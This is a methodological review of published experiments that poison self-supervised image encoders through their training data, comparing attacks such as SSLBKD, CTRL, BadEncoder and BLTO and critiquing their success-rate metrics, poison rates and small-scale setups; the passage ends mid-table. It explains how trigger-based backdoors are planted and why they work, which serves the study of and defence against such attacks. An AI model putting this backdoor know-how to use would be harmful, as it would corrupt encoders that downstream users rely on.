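# How far laboratory experiments on poisoning self-supervised image encoders can be trusted

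## What is encoder poisoning, and how is it tested in the laboratory?

Encoder poisoning is an attack on an image encoder through its training data. An image encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into a list of numbers, called features, which other programs use instead of the pixels. An attacker who slips altered pictures into the training data may be able to corrupt the features, and with them every program that relies on the encoder. Since about 2021, researchers have tested such attacks in the laboratory, mostly on networks and datasets far smaller than those in commercial use.

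Encoders are exposed to this kind of attack because of how people train and share them. A good encoder needs a great many images, and labeling images by hand is slow and expensive. Self-supervised learning avoids the need for labels by drawing the training task from the images themselves. One organization can train an encoder on images gathered from the web, and others can then build classifiers on it with a modest number of labeled examples each. In *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021) point to SEER, an encoder trained on a billion public Instagram images, and remark that surely nobody checked them for tampering.

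### Two ways to train without labels

Most of the attacks in this literature aim at contrastive-style methods. The training program takes an image and makes two randomly altered copies of it by cropping, flipping, recolouring or blurring. These random changes are augmentations. The program then adjusts the encoder so that both copies receive similar features. SimCLR, the method with which Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *BadEncoder*, explain the idea, also pushes copies of different images apart. From a batch of $N$ images it makes $2N$ copies, and for a copy $i$ and its partner $j$ it minimises

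$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

Here $z_i$ is a vector that a small extra network computes from the features of copy $i$, and $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine similarity of two vectors (how nearly they point the same way). The constant $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss separates close matches from distant ones. The loss is small when a copy resembles its partner much more than it resembles the rest of the batch.

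Among the other methods in this family, MoCo compares each copy with a queue of features from recent batches. BYOL and SimSiam have no term that explicitly pushes different images apart. MSF pulls each copy towards both its partner and the partner's nearest neighbours. *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes two pressures that SimCLR, BYOL and SimSiam share: alignment, which draws the copies of one image together, and uniformity, which spreads different images across the feature space.

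A masked autoencoder (MAE) learns by reconstructing hidden parts of an image from the parts left visible, without comparing two copies. After training, users keep the encoder and discard the half of the network that did the reconstructing. The encoder is usually a vision transformer (ViT), a network that processes an image as a sequence of small patches. The poisoning attacks described below mostly exploit training that pulls two copies together, so there is some reason to expect an MAE to respond to them differently. Saha and colleagues conjectured this but left it for others to investigate.

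### The four steps of an experiment

The attack by Saha and colleagues, which later papers call SSLBKD, is the usual baseline in this field, and most subsequent work uses its pipeline as a template.

1. The experimenters pick one class of the training set, say Rottweilers, as the target class, and a small coloured square as the trigger. They paste the square at random positions onto some of the Rottweiler pictures. The share of altered pictures in the whole training set is the poison rate: half of one class out of a hundred equal classes makes 0.5%.
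2. They train an encoder on the mixture with a standard self-supervised method, without labels and without any adjustment in the attacker's favour.
3. They freeze the encoder, so that its weights no longer change, and train a linear classifier on its features with a small set of clean labeled images. This classifier is the linear probe. Saha and colleagues keep the labeled images separate from the poisoned ones.
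4. They run the classifier on test images it has never seen, once as the images are and once with the square pasted on.

A second encoder, trained on the same dataset without the alterations, goes through the same steps and supplies the comparison.

The attacker changes no labels. In older backdoor attacks, on supervised learning, the attacker typically adds a trigger to pictures of many things and relabels them all as the target class, so the network trains directly on the false association. In encoder poisoning, pretraining uses no labels and the probe in step 3 trains on correct ones, so the poison can only act through the features. If the encoder places triggered images close to Rottweilers, a probe that has correctly learned where the Rottweilers lie will classify the triggered images as Rottweilers.

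Researchers disagree about why triggered images should end up there. Saha and colleagues reason that the square looks nearly the same in both copies of a picture, so detecting it is an easy way to make the copies match. Since the square appears only on Rottweilers, the encoder comes to treat it as part of what a Rottweiler looks like. In *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022) start from a different account, in which one random crop contains the trigger, the other contains the object, and training pulls the two together. The first account requires the trigger to remain in both copies, while the second requires the copies to show different things, so an experimenter who changes the cropping may also change which mechanism can operate. Sun and colleagues add that uniformity should work against the attacker under either account, because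 it pushes the poisoned images apart when the attacker needs them in one place.

### What the attacker wants, and how to score it

The attacker wants triggered images to be classified as the target class and everything else to work as before, so that the encoder's owner notices nothing. Jia and colleagues call these two aims the effectiveness goal and the utility goal. Researchers measure the first by the attack success rate (ASR) and the second by clean accuracy.

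Write $f$ for the frozen encoder. The linear probe assigns an image $x$ to the class $c$ with the highest score,

$$h(x) = \arg\max_c \,\big(w_c \cdot f(x) + b_c\big)$$

where training on labeled images sets the weights $w_c$ and the constants $b_c$, and nothing else. Let $D$ be the test set of images $x$ with true classes $y$, let $t$ be the target class, and let $x \oplus p$ stand for image $x$ with the trigger $p$ added. Then

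$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{|\{(x,y)\in D : h(x)=y\}|}{|D|}$$

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{|\{(x,y)\in D : y\neq t,\; h(x\oplus p)=t\}|}{|\{(x,y)\in D : y\neq t\}|}$$

ASR excludes test images that already belong to the target class, because assigning them to that class is correct and not a success for the attacker. The clean-encoder baseline is the same fraction for a probe built on the encoder trained without poison. An attack meets both aims when its ASR is far above that baseline and the two encoders have about the same clean accuracy.

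Published papers follow these definitions loosely, and a reader who compares tables should check four things.

- Jia and colleagues define ASR as a fraction of the triggered test images, without saying that they leave the target class out. With ten equal classes, a perfect classifier that ignored the trigger entirely would then score 10%, where the formula above gives zero.
- Saha and colleagues report a count of false positives, meaning triggered images wrongly assigned to the target class. Dividing by the number of triggered test images from other classes turns the count into an ASR.
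- The abbreviation BA, for "backdoored accuracy", has two uses. For Jia, Sun and Zhang and their colleagues it is the accuracy of the poisoned system on clean images. In Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025), *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, it falls as ASR rises, which makes sense only if it is accuracy on triggered images.
- The classifier on top is not always linear. Jia and colleagues use a network with two hidden layers, and Li, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, use a two-layer network by default.

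### The attacks that recur

Six attacks account for most of the published comparisons. They all work through the training data.

- SSLBKD, from Saha and colleagues, uses a visible patch on pictures of the target class.
- CTRL, from Li and colleagues, replaces the patch with a faint repeating pattern across the whole picture, which people can hardly see.
- PoisonedEncoder has no trigger. Liu, Jia and Gong (2022), in *PoisonedEncoder*, have the attacker choose particular unaltered test images in advance and try to get exactly those misclassified.
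- CorruptEncoder, from Zhang and colleagues, puts an object of the target class and the trigger together on an unrelated background, so that the attacker needs only a few pictures of the class.
- BLTO, from Sun and colleagues, uses a trigger that a neural network generates, and the pattern differs from one image to the next.
- Noisy Alignment, from Chen and colleagues, aims to make the encoder disregard everything else in a triggered picture, besides tying the trigger to the class.

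PoisonedEncoder's success rate is hard to compare with those of other attacks because it is the share of a few images chosen by the attacker, not of a test set, that are assigned to the classes the attacker wanted. In Liu and colleagues' default setting, the attacker picks one image per run, so each run either succeeds or fails, and the reported rate is the average over ten runs. A success rate of 0.8 would mean that eight of the ten runs succeeded, which is quite different from what a rate of 80% means for SSLBKD. Papers that use PoisonedEncoder as a baseline against attacks with triggers have to adapt it, and the adapted version is strictly speaking a different attack.

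### Poisoning the data or rewriting the encoder

BadEncoder, the attack of Jia and colleagues, often appears in the same tables, but it assumes far more access. The attacker takes a clean, trained encoder and trains it further so that triggered images get features like those of the target class, while other images keep their original features. This requires the encoder's weights, a stock of unlabeled images, at least one picture of the target class, and a victim who gets the encoder from the attacker. Jia and colleagues describe two such attackers, a dishonest provider and a third party who downloads a clean encoder, alters it and republishes it.

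A data poisoner needs some pictures of the target class, but has no access to the encoder's weights and does not supply the victim with an encoder. In Saha and colleagues' threat model, the attacker puts altered pictures on public websites and hopes that somebody's collection script picks them up. The attacker does not control the training and need not know the architecture, the optimiser or any other setting. Zhang and colleagues point out that direct modification of the weights is no longer a threat when the encoder comes from a trusted provider. Data poisoning remains a threat, because an honest provider can unknowingly collect bad pictures.

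The distinction matters when interpreting results. Chen and colleagues treat attacks with control over training as a theoretical upper bound and measure how far data poisoning falls short of it. Papers on defences often cover both kinds. For example, *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (2025) includes encoders attacked with BadEncoder and with CTRL. A high success rate for BadEncoder is evidence about the danger of downloading encoders from strangers, but it is very little evidence about how easily somebody could corrupt an encoder by posting pictures.

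### Three questions to put to any such experiment

Methodologists in the experimental sciences have long separated three ways in which a sound-looking result can mislead, and all of them apply here.

Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures what it is meant to capture. The attack success rate (ASR) is usually meant to show that an attacker can control systems built on the encoder. But the experimenter counts only how often one classifier gives one particular answer on one set of test images, with the trigger placed in a certain way. The result may not carry over to real users, who may fine-tune the encoder by training it further on labeled data together with the classifier, instead of leaving it frozen. If their task doesn't include the target class, the ASR is undefined. Li and colleagues met this problem when they pretrained on one dataset and classified another,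 so they measured the drop in accuracy on triggered images instead. That drop is a reasonable measure of damage, but it doesn't show that the attacker can choose the answer.

An experiment has internal validity if the poison caused the measured effect. A patch can hide part of the object and so cause errors in any encoder, and a trigger can happen to look like the target class. Saha and colleagues guard against the first problem by testing a poisoned and a clean encoder on images with and without the trigger, and attributing only the difference between the encoders to the poison. They also repeat the experiment with ten different pairs of class and trigger, so a chance resemblance is less likely to drive the average. Resemblance is a greater danger with learned triggers. Chen and colleagues found that BLTO's triggers look enough like the target class to mislead a clean encoder, so they normalise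 BLTO's ASR by that of a clean encoder.

Comparisons between training methods can also leave the cause of a difference unclear. Saha and colleagues tested their contrastive-style methods on ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, with a linear probe. They tested MAE on ViT-B, a much larger vision transformer, and fine-tuned the whole model because a linear probe on few labels worked poorly with MAE features. Since the training method, architecture and evaluation all changed, any of them could explain a difference in outcome between MAE and the other methods. Saha and colleagues name the fine-tuning as a possible explanation.

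External validity is the extent to which a result holds outside the experiment. In the laboratory, researchers put the poisoned images straight into the training set, whereas the attacker in the threat model has to get them past a crawler and any filtering that follows. Researchers also work mostly with ResNet-18 and a hundred or fewer classes, partly because many groups can't afford larger runs. Some quantities change with scale regardless of how the network is trained. For example, an attacker who alters images of a single class can poison at most 1% of a dataset with a hundred equal classes, and at most 0.1% of one with a thousand.

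## Which setups do the published studies use, and why?

Nearly every study of data poisoning against image encoders trains the same small network, ResNet-18, on one of three benchmark datasets. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each contain 50,000 training photographs of 32×32 pixels, divided into 10 and 100 classes. ImageNet-100 contains 100 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet-1k, with about 1,300 training photographs per class. The studies differ considerably in training length, number of poisoned images, number of labels and sometimes image size.

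The table covers the six recurring attacks and one recent defence, *DEFUSE* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2026), which rebuilds a picture from an encoder's features and treats a poor match with the original as a sign of a backdoor. For PoisonedEncoder and BLTO, the table uses later groups' reruns because they share a setup with the other attacks. The last column gives the poisoned encoders' accuracy on unaltered test images. A dash marks a missing figure.

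| Study | Data | Encoder | Method | Epochs | Poisoned images | Classifier | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSLBKD, Saha and colleagues | ImageNet-100 | ResNet-18; ViT-B for MAE | MoCo v2, BYOL, MSF, MAE | 200; MAE 800 | about 650 (0.5%) | linear, on 1% or 10% of labels; fine-tuning for MAE | 50–62% with 1% of labels, 62–73% with 10%; MAE 65% |
| CTRL, Li and colleagues | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 at 32×32; ImageNet-100 at 64×64 | ResNet-18 | SimCLR, BYOL, SimSiam | 500 | 500, 500 and 1,300 (1%) | two-layer network, 50 labels per class | CIFAR-10 81–82%; CIFAR-100 48–53%; ImageNet-100 40–46% |
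| PoisonedEncoder, rerun by Li and colleagues | as for CTRL | ResNet-18 | as for CTRL | 500 | 1% | as for CTRL | CIFAR-10 81–82%; CIFAR-100 48–52%; ImageNet-100 42–45% |
| CorruptEncoder, Zhang and colleagues | ImageNet-100 | ResNet-18 | MoCo v2; also SimCLR, MSF, SwAV | – | 0.5% | linear | – |
| Noisy Alignment, Chen and colleagues | ImageNet-100; CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | MoCo v2, BYOL, SimSiam, SimCLR | 300 | about 650 (0.5%); about 2,500 (5%, stated as 0.5%) | linear | ImageNet-100 67–79%; CIFAR-10 68–90% |
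| BLTO, rerun by Chen and colleagues | as for Noisy Alignment | ResNet-18 | as for Noisy Alignment | 300 | as for Noisy Alignment | linear | ImageNet-100 66–72%; CIFAR-10 70–83% |
| DEFUSE, Chen and colleagues | ImageNet-100 at 224×224 | ResNet-18 | SimSiam | – | 650 (0.5%) | – | 65–66% |

SwAV is a contrastive-style method that sorts the copies of an image into clusters and trains the encoder to make their assignments agree. Where the table gives no resolution for ImageNet-100, the images were probably 224×224 pixels, because that is the usual training size and the 50×50 trigger that several groups use would fill most of a 64×64 image.

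Studies use the name ImageNet-100 for more than one dataset. Li and colleagues shrink the pictures to 64×64, which leaves about a twelfth of the pixels of the standard size. They give no reason, but training on smaller pictures takes much less computation. They say only that their hundred classes were randomly selected, whereas for both Noisy Alignment and DEFUSE, Chen and colleagues reuse the split that Saha and colleagues published. A hundred classes that include thirty dog breeds would be harder to tell apart than a hundred unrelated objects, so the choice of classes alone can change accuracy.

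The studies also train their classifiers on different data. Saha and colleagues use 1% of the labels, or about 13 pictures per class, and repeat the evaluation with 10%. Li and colleagues draw 50 labeled pictures per class from the test set and then report accuracy on the full test set. The training pictures make up a twentieth of the test set on CIFAR-10, half on CIFAR-100, and all of it on ImageNet-100, which has 5,000 test pictures in 100 classes. Taken literally, this means they tested the ImageNet-100 classifier on the pictures they had trained it on. The accuracy of 40–46% looks low for such a test, so they may have handled ImageNet-100 differently, or 20 epochs of training may have been too few for the classifier to memorise anything. Either way, the figure is not comparable with accuracies measured on unseen pictures.

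### Why the experiments are small

Saha and colleagues chose ResNet-18 and ImageNet-100 so that they could run a large study "without being bogged down by computing constraints". They point out that many research groups lack the fast GPUs that self-supervised training needs. According to their appendix, training one MoCo v2 encoder took about 12 hours on two RTX 2080 Ti cards, or 24 GPU-hours. MSF took the same number of GPU-hours, and BYOL took twice as many. An MAE took 15 hours on eight larger cards, or 120 GPU-hours.

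They trained each method on ten pairs of target class and trigger, plus one clean encoder for comparison. For these four methods alone, that takes roughly 2,400 GPU-hours, not counting the experiments with other poison rates. If compute grows in proportion to the number of images, the same runs on ImageNet-1k would take about 24,000 GPU-hours.

The other groups had similarly limited computing power. Zhang and colleagues give "limited computing resources" as their reason for pretraining on a hundred classes, and they trained more than 220 encoders. If each encoder took as long to train as one of Saha's MoCo v2 runs, the total would be over 5,000 GPU-hours. Li and colleagues ran everything on a single workstation with four GPUs.

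There is a good argument for spending a fixed budget on many runs with small encoders, because the outcome of a poisoning experiment depends heavily on which class the attacker picks. In Saha and colleagues' MoCo v2 runs, the number of triggered test images wrongly assigned to the target class was 96 when the target was pickup trucks and 1,480 when it was tabby cats, with the same poison rate and training recipe. A group that had done only one run might have reported either number. Their ImageNet-1k table has only one pair of class and trigger. Small encoders also let researchers change one setting at a time, which is the only clean way to learn whether that setting matters.

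The other reason is comparability, which is why later studies still use the original setup. Saha and colleagues took their ten trigger patches from earlier work on supervised backdoors and kept its numbering so that others could reproduce the runs. In the Noisy Alignment paper, Chen and colleagues reused those patches, the class split, the number of poisoned images and most of the training settings, but lengthened training from 200 to 300 epochs because self-supervised methods usually need longer to converge. Among other combinations, Zhang and colleagues use the same dataset for pretraining and classification to match Saha and colleagues.

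The studies' setups match less closely than they sound. Chen and colleagues write that they matched their hyperparameters to SSLBKD, but their MoCo v2 runs use batches of 512 images where Saha and colleagues used 256, at the same learning rate. Li and colleagues leave blurring out of their augmentations, while Chen and colleagues blur copies with a probability of one half. Probes can differ even within a single paper. Saha and colleagues train the BYOL probe for 500 epochs with one optimiser and the MoCo v2 and MSF probes for 40 epochs with another. Each method comes with its own recommended recipe, so these differences are not careless, but a table that compares BYOL with MoCo v2 is comparing whole recipes rather than the two methods alone.

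If ResNet-18 trained for 200 epochs on a hundred tidy classes is unusually easy or hard to poison, every paper that uses this setup has the same bias, and agreement among the papers does not reveal it.

### What a poison rate of 0.5% amounts to

ImageNet-100 has about 1,300 training pictures per class and about 130,000 in all. Half of one class is therefore 650 pictures, and 650 out of 130,000 is 0.5%. On this dataset the three descriptions are the same quantity, and they come apart as soon as the dataset changes:

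| Dataset | Training images | Images per class | 0.5% of the dataset | Half of one class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 5,000 | 250 images | 2,500 images (5%) |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 500 | 250 images | 250 images (0.5%) |
| ImageNet-100 | about 130,000 | about 1,300 | 650 images | 650 images (0.5%) |
| ImageNet-1k | about 1.3 million | about 1,300 | 6,500 images | 650 images (0.05%) |

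Poisoning 0.5% of ImageNet-1k would take 6,500 images, five times as many as the target class contains. Only an attack like CorruptEncoder, which needs just a few images of the class, could reach that rate.

Li and colleagues' default of poisoning 1% of the training images is also high relative to the size of the target class. It equals a tenth of the class on CIFAR-10 and the entire class on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100. On the latter two, if the altered pictures replace the originals, the encoder never sees the target class without the trigger. Saha and colleagues also tested 1%, but as an upper bound on what their attack could achieve. An attacker is very unlikely to control every picture of a class on the web unless the class is very rare.

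Saha and colleagues suspect that a few hundred poisoned pictures might be enough in a much larger dataset, even at a tiny poisoning rate. Their test of lower rates can't confirm this, because the rate, the number of poisoned pictures and the poisoned share of the target class all fell together. At the lowest rate, 0.05% or 65 pictures, the attack had almost no effect. To find out which of the three matters, an experimenter would have to keep the number of poisoned pictures fixed and add clean ones, both within the target class and outside it.

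Two papers state poisoning rates that don't match their own sample counts. In one, Li and colleagues report that CTRL still works on CIFAR-10 at "a 0.5% poisoning ratio (100 out of 50,000 training samples)". But 100 out of 50,000 is 0.2%, and 0.5% would be 250. Their appendix confirms the 50,000 but doesn't resolve the mismatch, so a reader can't tell whether they poisoned 100 samples or 250. This matters somewhat because they offer the result as evidence that the attack is practical.

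The mismatch in the Noisy Alignment paper is larger. Chen and colleagues give a poisoning rate of 0.5% for both ImageNet-100 and CIFAR-10, but they inject about 650 pictures into the first and about 2,500 into the second, which is 5% of CIFAR-10. Here the count is probably right and the rate wrong, because 2,500 is half of a CIFAR-10 class, just as 650 is half of an ImageNet-100 class. They also tested how many pictures of the target class the attack needs on CIFAR-10 and found that its success levelled off at around 1,000, which would be odd if only 250 pictures were poisoned. The appendix does not correct the rate, but the released code should settle both cases. Until somebody checks it, the CIFAR-10 results for Noisy Alignment, and for the attacks rerun beside it, are best read as results at 5%, ten times the rate that the paper gives as an example of what its attacker can inject.

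### How good the laboratory encoders are

Clean accuracy also shows how well the encoders learned, but only after accounting for the number of labels used to train the probe. Saha and colleagues' clean MoCo v2 encoder scores 49.9% with 1% of the labels and 62.2% with 10%, and their clean BYOL encoder scores 60.0% and 72.9%, even though each encoder is the same at both label counts.

Longer training also helps. Chen and colleagues train for 300 epochs instead of 200 and use 10% of the data for the probe, and their clean encoders reach 66.5% accuracy with MoCo v2 and 80.1% with BYOL. Some of that gain may come from the larger batches or from rescaling the features before the probe. Li and colleagues extended SimCLR training on CIFAR-10 from 600 to 1,000 epochs, which raised accuracy from 80.5% to 83.9%.

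The same methods reach higher accuracy when their developers train them fully. SimSiam's developers reported about 92% on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 after 800 epochs and a probe trained on all the labels. The SimSiam encoders in the poisoning studies reach 82% in Li and colleagues' setup and 71% in Chen and colleagues'. MoCo v2's developers reported 71% on all thousand classes of ImageNet-1k, using a ResNet-50 (a network about twice the size) and 800 epochs. That is higher than the poisoning studies get from MoCo v2 on a hundred classes. Fewer labels and shorter training each explain part of the shortfall, but the published figures don't allow a clean split between the two.

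Some clean accuracies also vary in ways that the poison can hardly explain. On ImageNet-100, Chen and colleagues' clean BYOL encoder scores 80.1%. Their BYOL encoders poisoned with SSLBKD and Noisy Alignment score 80.3% and 79.2%, but those poisoned with CorruptEncoder and BLTO score 73.3% and 72.1%. Chen and colleagues conclude that all the attacks preserve the encoder's usefulness, which is hard to reconcile with a loss of seven or eight points. On CIFAR-10, the clean MoCo v2 encoder scores 69.0%, while the encoders poisoned with SSLBKD, CTRL, BLTO and Noisy Alignment all score between 82% and 83%. Altered pictures should not improve an encoder by 13 points. Different probe settings or ordinary variation between training runs are more likely causes, but the table of results has no repeated runs that would show how large that variation is. A gap of a few points in clean accuracy between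 two attacks is therefore weak evidence that one is stealthier.

### The distance to production encoders

Companies release a different kind of encoder for general use. Meta's DINOv2 (2023) and DINOv3 (2025), which learn from images alone, are widely used examples.

| Encoder | Training images | Parameters | Selection of images | Training task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory ResNet-18 | 50,000 to 130,000 | about 11 million | a benchmark with equal, hand-checked classes | usually matching two copies of an image |
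| DINOv2, largest version | 142 million | about 1.1 billion | web pictures that resemble those in existing datasets, without near-duplicates | matching copies and predicting the features of hidden patches |
| DINOv3, largest version | about 1.7 billion | about 6.7 billion | a selection from some 17 billion public Instagram pictures, plus standard datasets | as for DINOv2, with an extra term that keeps patch features stable |

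DINOv2 was trained on about 1,100 times as many images as ImageNet-100 provides, and its largest version has a hundred times as many parameters as a ResNet-18. A poison rate of 0.5% would mean altering 710,000 images, while the 650 poisoned images of the standard experiment would make up fewer than five in every million. The danger therefore looks very different depending on whether an attacker needs the same rate or the same number of poisoned images as in the laboratory, and experiments on small datasets leave that question open.

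Filtering the training data changes the problem in a way that increasing its size does not, because a poisoned picture has to pass the filter. For DINOv2, Meta's engineers kept web pictures only if they resembled pictures in existing collections such as ImageNet. A photograph of a Rottweiler with a small coloured square would probably pass such a filter. A composite of an object and a trigger on an unrelated background might be less likely to pass, and removing near-duplicates could remove some of the poisoned pictures in an attack that pastes the same three objects repeatedly. These are guesses, but an experimenter could test them by running existing poisons through a comparable filter, without a large training run.

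The training task differs as well. DINOv2 pulls the features of different crops together, as contrastive-style methods do, and also predicts the features of hidden patches, which is closer to what an MAE does. Saha and colleagues found contrastive-style methods easier to poison than their MAE, but their experiment changed several things at once. Their result doesn't support a firm prediction for an encoder trained on both tasks.

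One shortcut is to start from a production encoder that someone else has already trained. Besides its ResNet-18 encoders, DEFUSE includes CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. Chen and colleagues use the ViT-B version and a set of 50,000 pairs, 500 of which they poison. The network is of realistic size and quality, but the poison is introduced after OpenAI's training and makes up 1% of a small extra dataset. This resembles a company adapting a downloaded model on its own contaminated data. If an attacker planted poison on the web before the original training, it would be mixed in with 400 million pairs.

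## What does a reported attack success rate measure?

Saha and colleagues counted false positives for SSLBKD, while most later groups give percentages, so the counts must be converted before SSLBKD can be compared with later attacks. They pasted the trigger onto all 5,000 pictures in the ImageNet-100 validation set, which has 50 per class. The 4,950 pictures from the 99 non-target classes could become false positives. Over ten pairs of target class and trigger, with a probe trained on 1% of the labels, they counted on average 461 false positives for MoCo v2, 830 for MSF and 1,442 for BYOL, which are ASRs of 9.3%, 16.8% and 29.1%. Clean encoders assigned between 13 and 23 of the same triggered pictures to the target class, which is less than 0.5%.

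When they introduce CTRL, Li and colleagues say that SSLBKD succeeds at most 2% of the time on ImageNet-100. The three averages are all higher than that, and in Li and colleagues' own rerun SSLBKD scored 10.2% with SimCLR, 7.6% with BYOL and 5.5% with SimSiam. The 2% figure may come from an encoder that Saha and colleagues trained on ImageNet-1k with Rottweiler as the only target class. That encoder produced 1,013 false positives on 49,950 pictures, or 2.0%.

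That 2.0% is a better result for the attacker than it looks. With a thousand classes, random guessing would pick the target class 0.1% of the time, and the clean encoder's classifier picked it at the same rate, for 52 triggered pictures. The poisoned encoder's classifier picked it for about 19 times as many. On ImageNet-100, with the same class and trigger but half as many poisoned pictures, the count rose about 18-fold, from 25 to 458.

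The floor also depends on what a group divides by. Li and colleagues divide by the whole test set, target class included, which puts the floor on CIFAR-10 near 10% instead of zero. Their clean encoders score between 9.9% and 12.2%, so PoisonedEncoder's 10.7% to 11.1% in their table is no effect at all. If $a$ is the share of triggered target-class pictures that the classifier still assigns to the target, their figure relates to the ASR defined earlier by

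$$\text{ASR}_{\text{all}} = 0.1\,a + 0.9\,\text{ASR}$$

If $a$ is close to 1, SSLBKD's success rate with SimCLR falls from 33.2% to 25.8%, while CTRL's falls from 85.3% to 83.7%. The choice of denominator inflates the rates of weak attacks most. With a hundred classes, it adds at most one percentage point.

ASR also counts only one wrong answer. In the ImageNet-1k run, the trigger cut the accuracy of the poisoned encoder's classifier by 10.2 points, from 29.7% to 19.5%. The same trigger lowered accuracy by 4.9 points with the clean encoder, presumably because the square covers part of the object. The other 5.3 points amount to about 2,650 pictures, far more than the 1,013 classified as Rottweiler, the target. Rottweiler was one of the five most frequent wrong answers, and the other four were also dogs: Doberman, Staffordshire bullterrier, schipperke and EntleBucher. The 2% ASR therefore understates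 the attack's success for an attacker who would accept any dog.

### Ten runs behind one average

Saha and colleagues list the count for every pair of class and trigger. Converted to ASR, the results look like this:

| Target class (trigger number) | BYOL | MSF | MoCo v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas mask (17) | 74.4% | 26.4% | 4.7% |
| Goose (15) | 53.2% | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Tabby cat (11) | 37.8% | 0.7% | 29.9% |
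| Laptop (14) | 36.8% | 26.7% | 10.6% |
| Pirate ship (16) | 21.1% | 29.0% | 9.4% |
| Rottweiler (10) | 19.5% | 0.3% | 9.3% |
| Ambulance (12) | 18.5% | 50.9% | 2.1% |
| American lobster (19) | 16.6% | 2.1% | 13.2% |
| Pickup truck (13) | 7.6% | 6.7% | 1.9% |
| Vacuum cleaner (18) | 5.8% | 12.6% | 4.9% |
| Average | 29.1% | 16.8% | 9.3% |

BYOL's attack success rate averages 29%, but the nearest run is almost eight points from that average, half the runs are below 20%, and two are above 50%. MSF's rate ranges from 51% for ambulances to 0.3% for Rottweilers, where the attack had no effect: the poisoned encoder produced 14 false positives and the clean encoder 15.

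Whether MoCo v2 or MSF appears more vulnerable can depend on the category tested. An experiment with only tabby cats would have found MoCo v2 about forty times as vulnerable as MSF, while one with only ambulances would have found MSF more than twenty times as vulnerable as MoCo v2.

The table doesn't show why the runs differ so much, because each class always came with the same trigger and Saha and colleagues report one training run per pair. Gas masks may be an easy target for BYOL, or trigger 17 may be an unusually effective patch. The random seed, which fixes the network's starting weights and the order of the images, may also have mattered. Separating these explanations would require swapping triggers between classes and repeating the runs with new seeds. The pairing of class and trigger probably explains part of the difference, because laptops came out above average for all three methods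 and pickup trucks below average for all three. Tabby cats were not consistently above or below average.

The large test set makes these results look more precise than they are. With 4,950 pictures, the sampling error on an ASR of 29% is about 1.3 points either way, but that describes only one trained encoder. If the ten pairs are a sample of the pairs an attacker might choose, the usual 95% interval for the average ASR is about 14% to 45% for BYOL, 5% to 28% for MSF and 3% to 15% for MoCo v2. These intervals are rough because each is based on only ten skewed values, but they are the relevant ones for a claim about the attack in general.

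Ten runs can still be enough to compare methods if every method is tested on the same ten pairs. BYOL had a higher ASR than MoCo v2 on all ten, which would happen about once in a thousand times if the two methods were equally vulnerable. MSF had a higher ASR than MoCo v2 on only seven, so its higher average is much weaker evidence that it is more vulnerable.

Many studies have less to work with. Sun and colleagues chose one target class per dataset for BLTO: truck on CIFAR-10, apple on CIFAR-100 and nautilus on ImageNet-100. Their ASRs for nautilus, from 96.5% to 99.8%, leave almost no room for a luckier class to do better, but other classes could do worse. Their rerun of SSLBKD on the same class scored between 6% and 14%, even with 1% of the images poisoned. Those values are close to what Saha and colleagues got for their less successful classes. Some of the gap between the two attacks may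 therefore come from nautilus being a poor target for a patch, and a single class can't show how much. (Reruns by different groups differ for other reasons too.)

The right success rate also depends on whether the attacker can choose the target class. For an attacker who needs one particular class and has no say in which, it is the average over random classes. An attacker who would accept any class can first test the attack on a small encoder and pick the class that worked best. If the ranking of classes carries over from one training run to the next, this attacker's success rate could be closer to the highest in the table than to the average. Ten single runs are not enough to show whether the ranking carries over.

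### When the trigger works without the poison

The clean-encoder baseline hardly matters for SSLBKD, because a square of random colours almost never looks like the target class, but it changes the result for BLTO. Sun and colleagues train BLTO's trigger generator to give the altered picture features close to those of the target class, so that the trigger survives contrastive training. As a likely side effect, the altered picture resembles the target class for any encoder, poisoned or not. The generator's design comes from published code for transferable targeted perturbations, which are changes to an image meant to fool networks that nobody has tampered with.

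In the Noisy Alignment paper, Chen and colleagues reran BLTO on CIFAR-10 and measured an attack success rate of 99.1% with MoCo v2. They also report that BLTO's trigger reaches 80–90% without any backdoor training, so they add a corrected row to their table, in which the MoCo v2 figure drops to 13.1%.

They describe the correction as normalising BLTO's ASR by that of the uninfected model. Normalising usually means dividing, but dividing 99.1 by a number between 80 and 90 gives more than 100%. Subtraction fits the corrected figures, because it implies clean-encoder rates of 86.0% for MoCo v2, 90.3% for BYOL, 81.4% for SimSiam and 83.1% for SimCLR, which match the range they state.

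Subtraction is one of two sensible corrections. Write $p$ for the ASR on the poisoned encoder and $c$ for the ASR on the clean one. Then

$$\text{added} = p - c, \qquad \text{captured} = \frac{p - c}{1 - c}$$

For MoCo v2 the added ASR is 99.1 − 86.0 = 13.1 points. The clean encoder left 14.0% of the triggered pictures outside the target class, so the poison captured 13.1 of the 14.0 available points, or about 94%. Entomologists call the formula for this captured share Abbott's formula and have used it since the 1920s to discount the insects in a pesticide trial that would have died anyway.

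The added ASR measures how many more triggered pictures reach the target class because somebody poisoned the training data. The encoder's owner needs this number to decide how much effort to put into cleaning the data. Filtering out every one of BLTO's poisoned pictures would bring the ASR down from 99% to 86%. The owner would still have a serious problem, but it would no longer be poisoning, because the trigger usually works even on an encoder trained on clean data.

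The captured share measures how well the poison works on pictures that the trigger alone can't move. It therefore comes closer to showing whether training has tied the trigger to the class. However, it is based on fewer pictures, and it assumes that pictures the trigger moved on the clean encoder would also move on the poisoned one, although the two networks were trained separately.

The same arithmetic for all of Chen and colleagues' BLTO results gives:

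| Dataset | Method | ASR, poisoned encoder | ASR, clean encoder (implied) | Added (points) | Captured |
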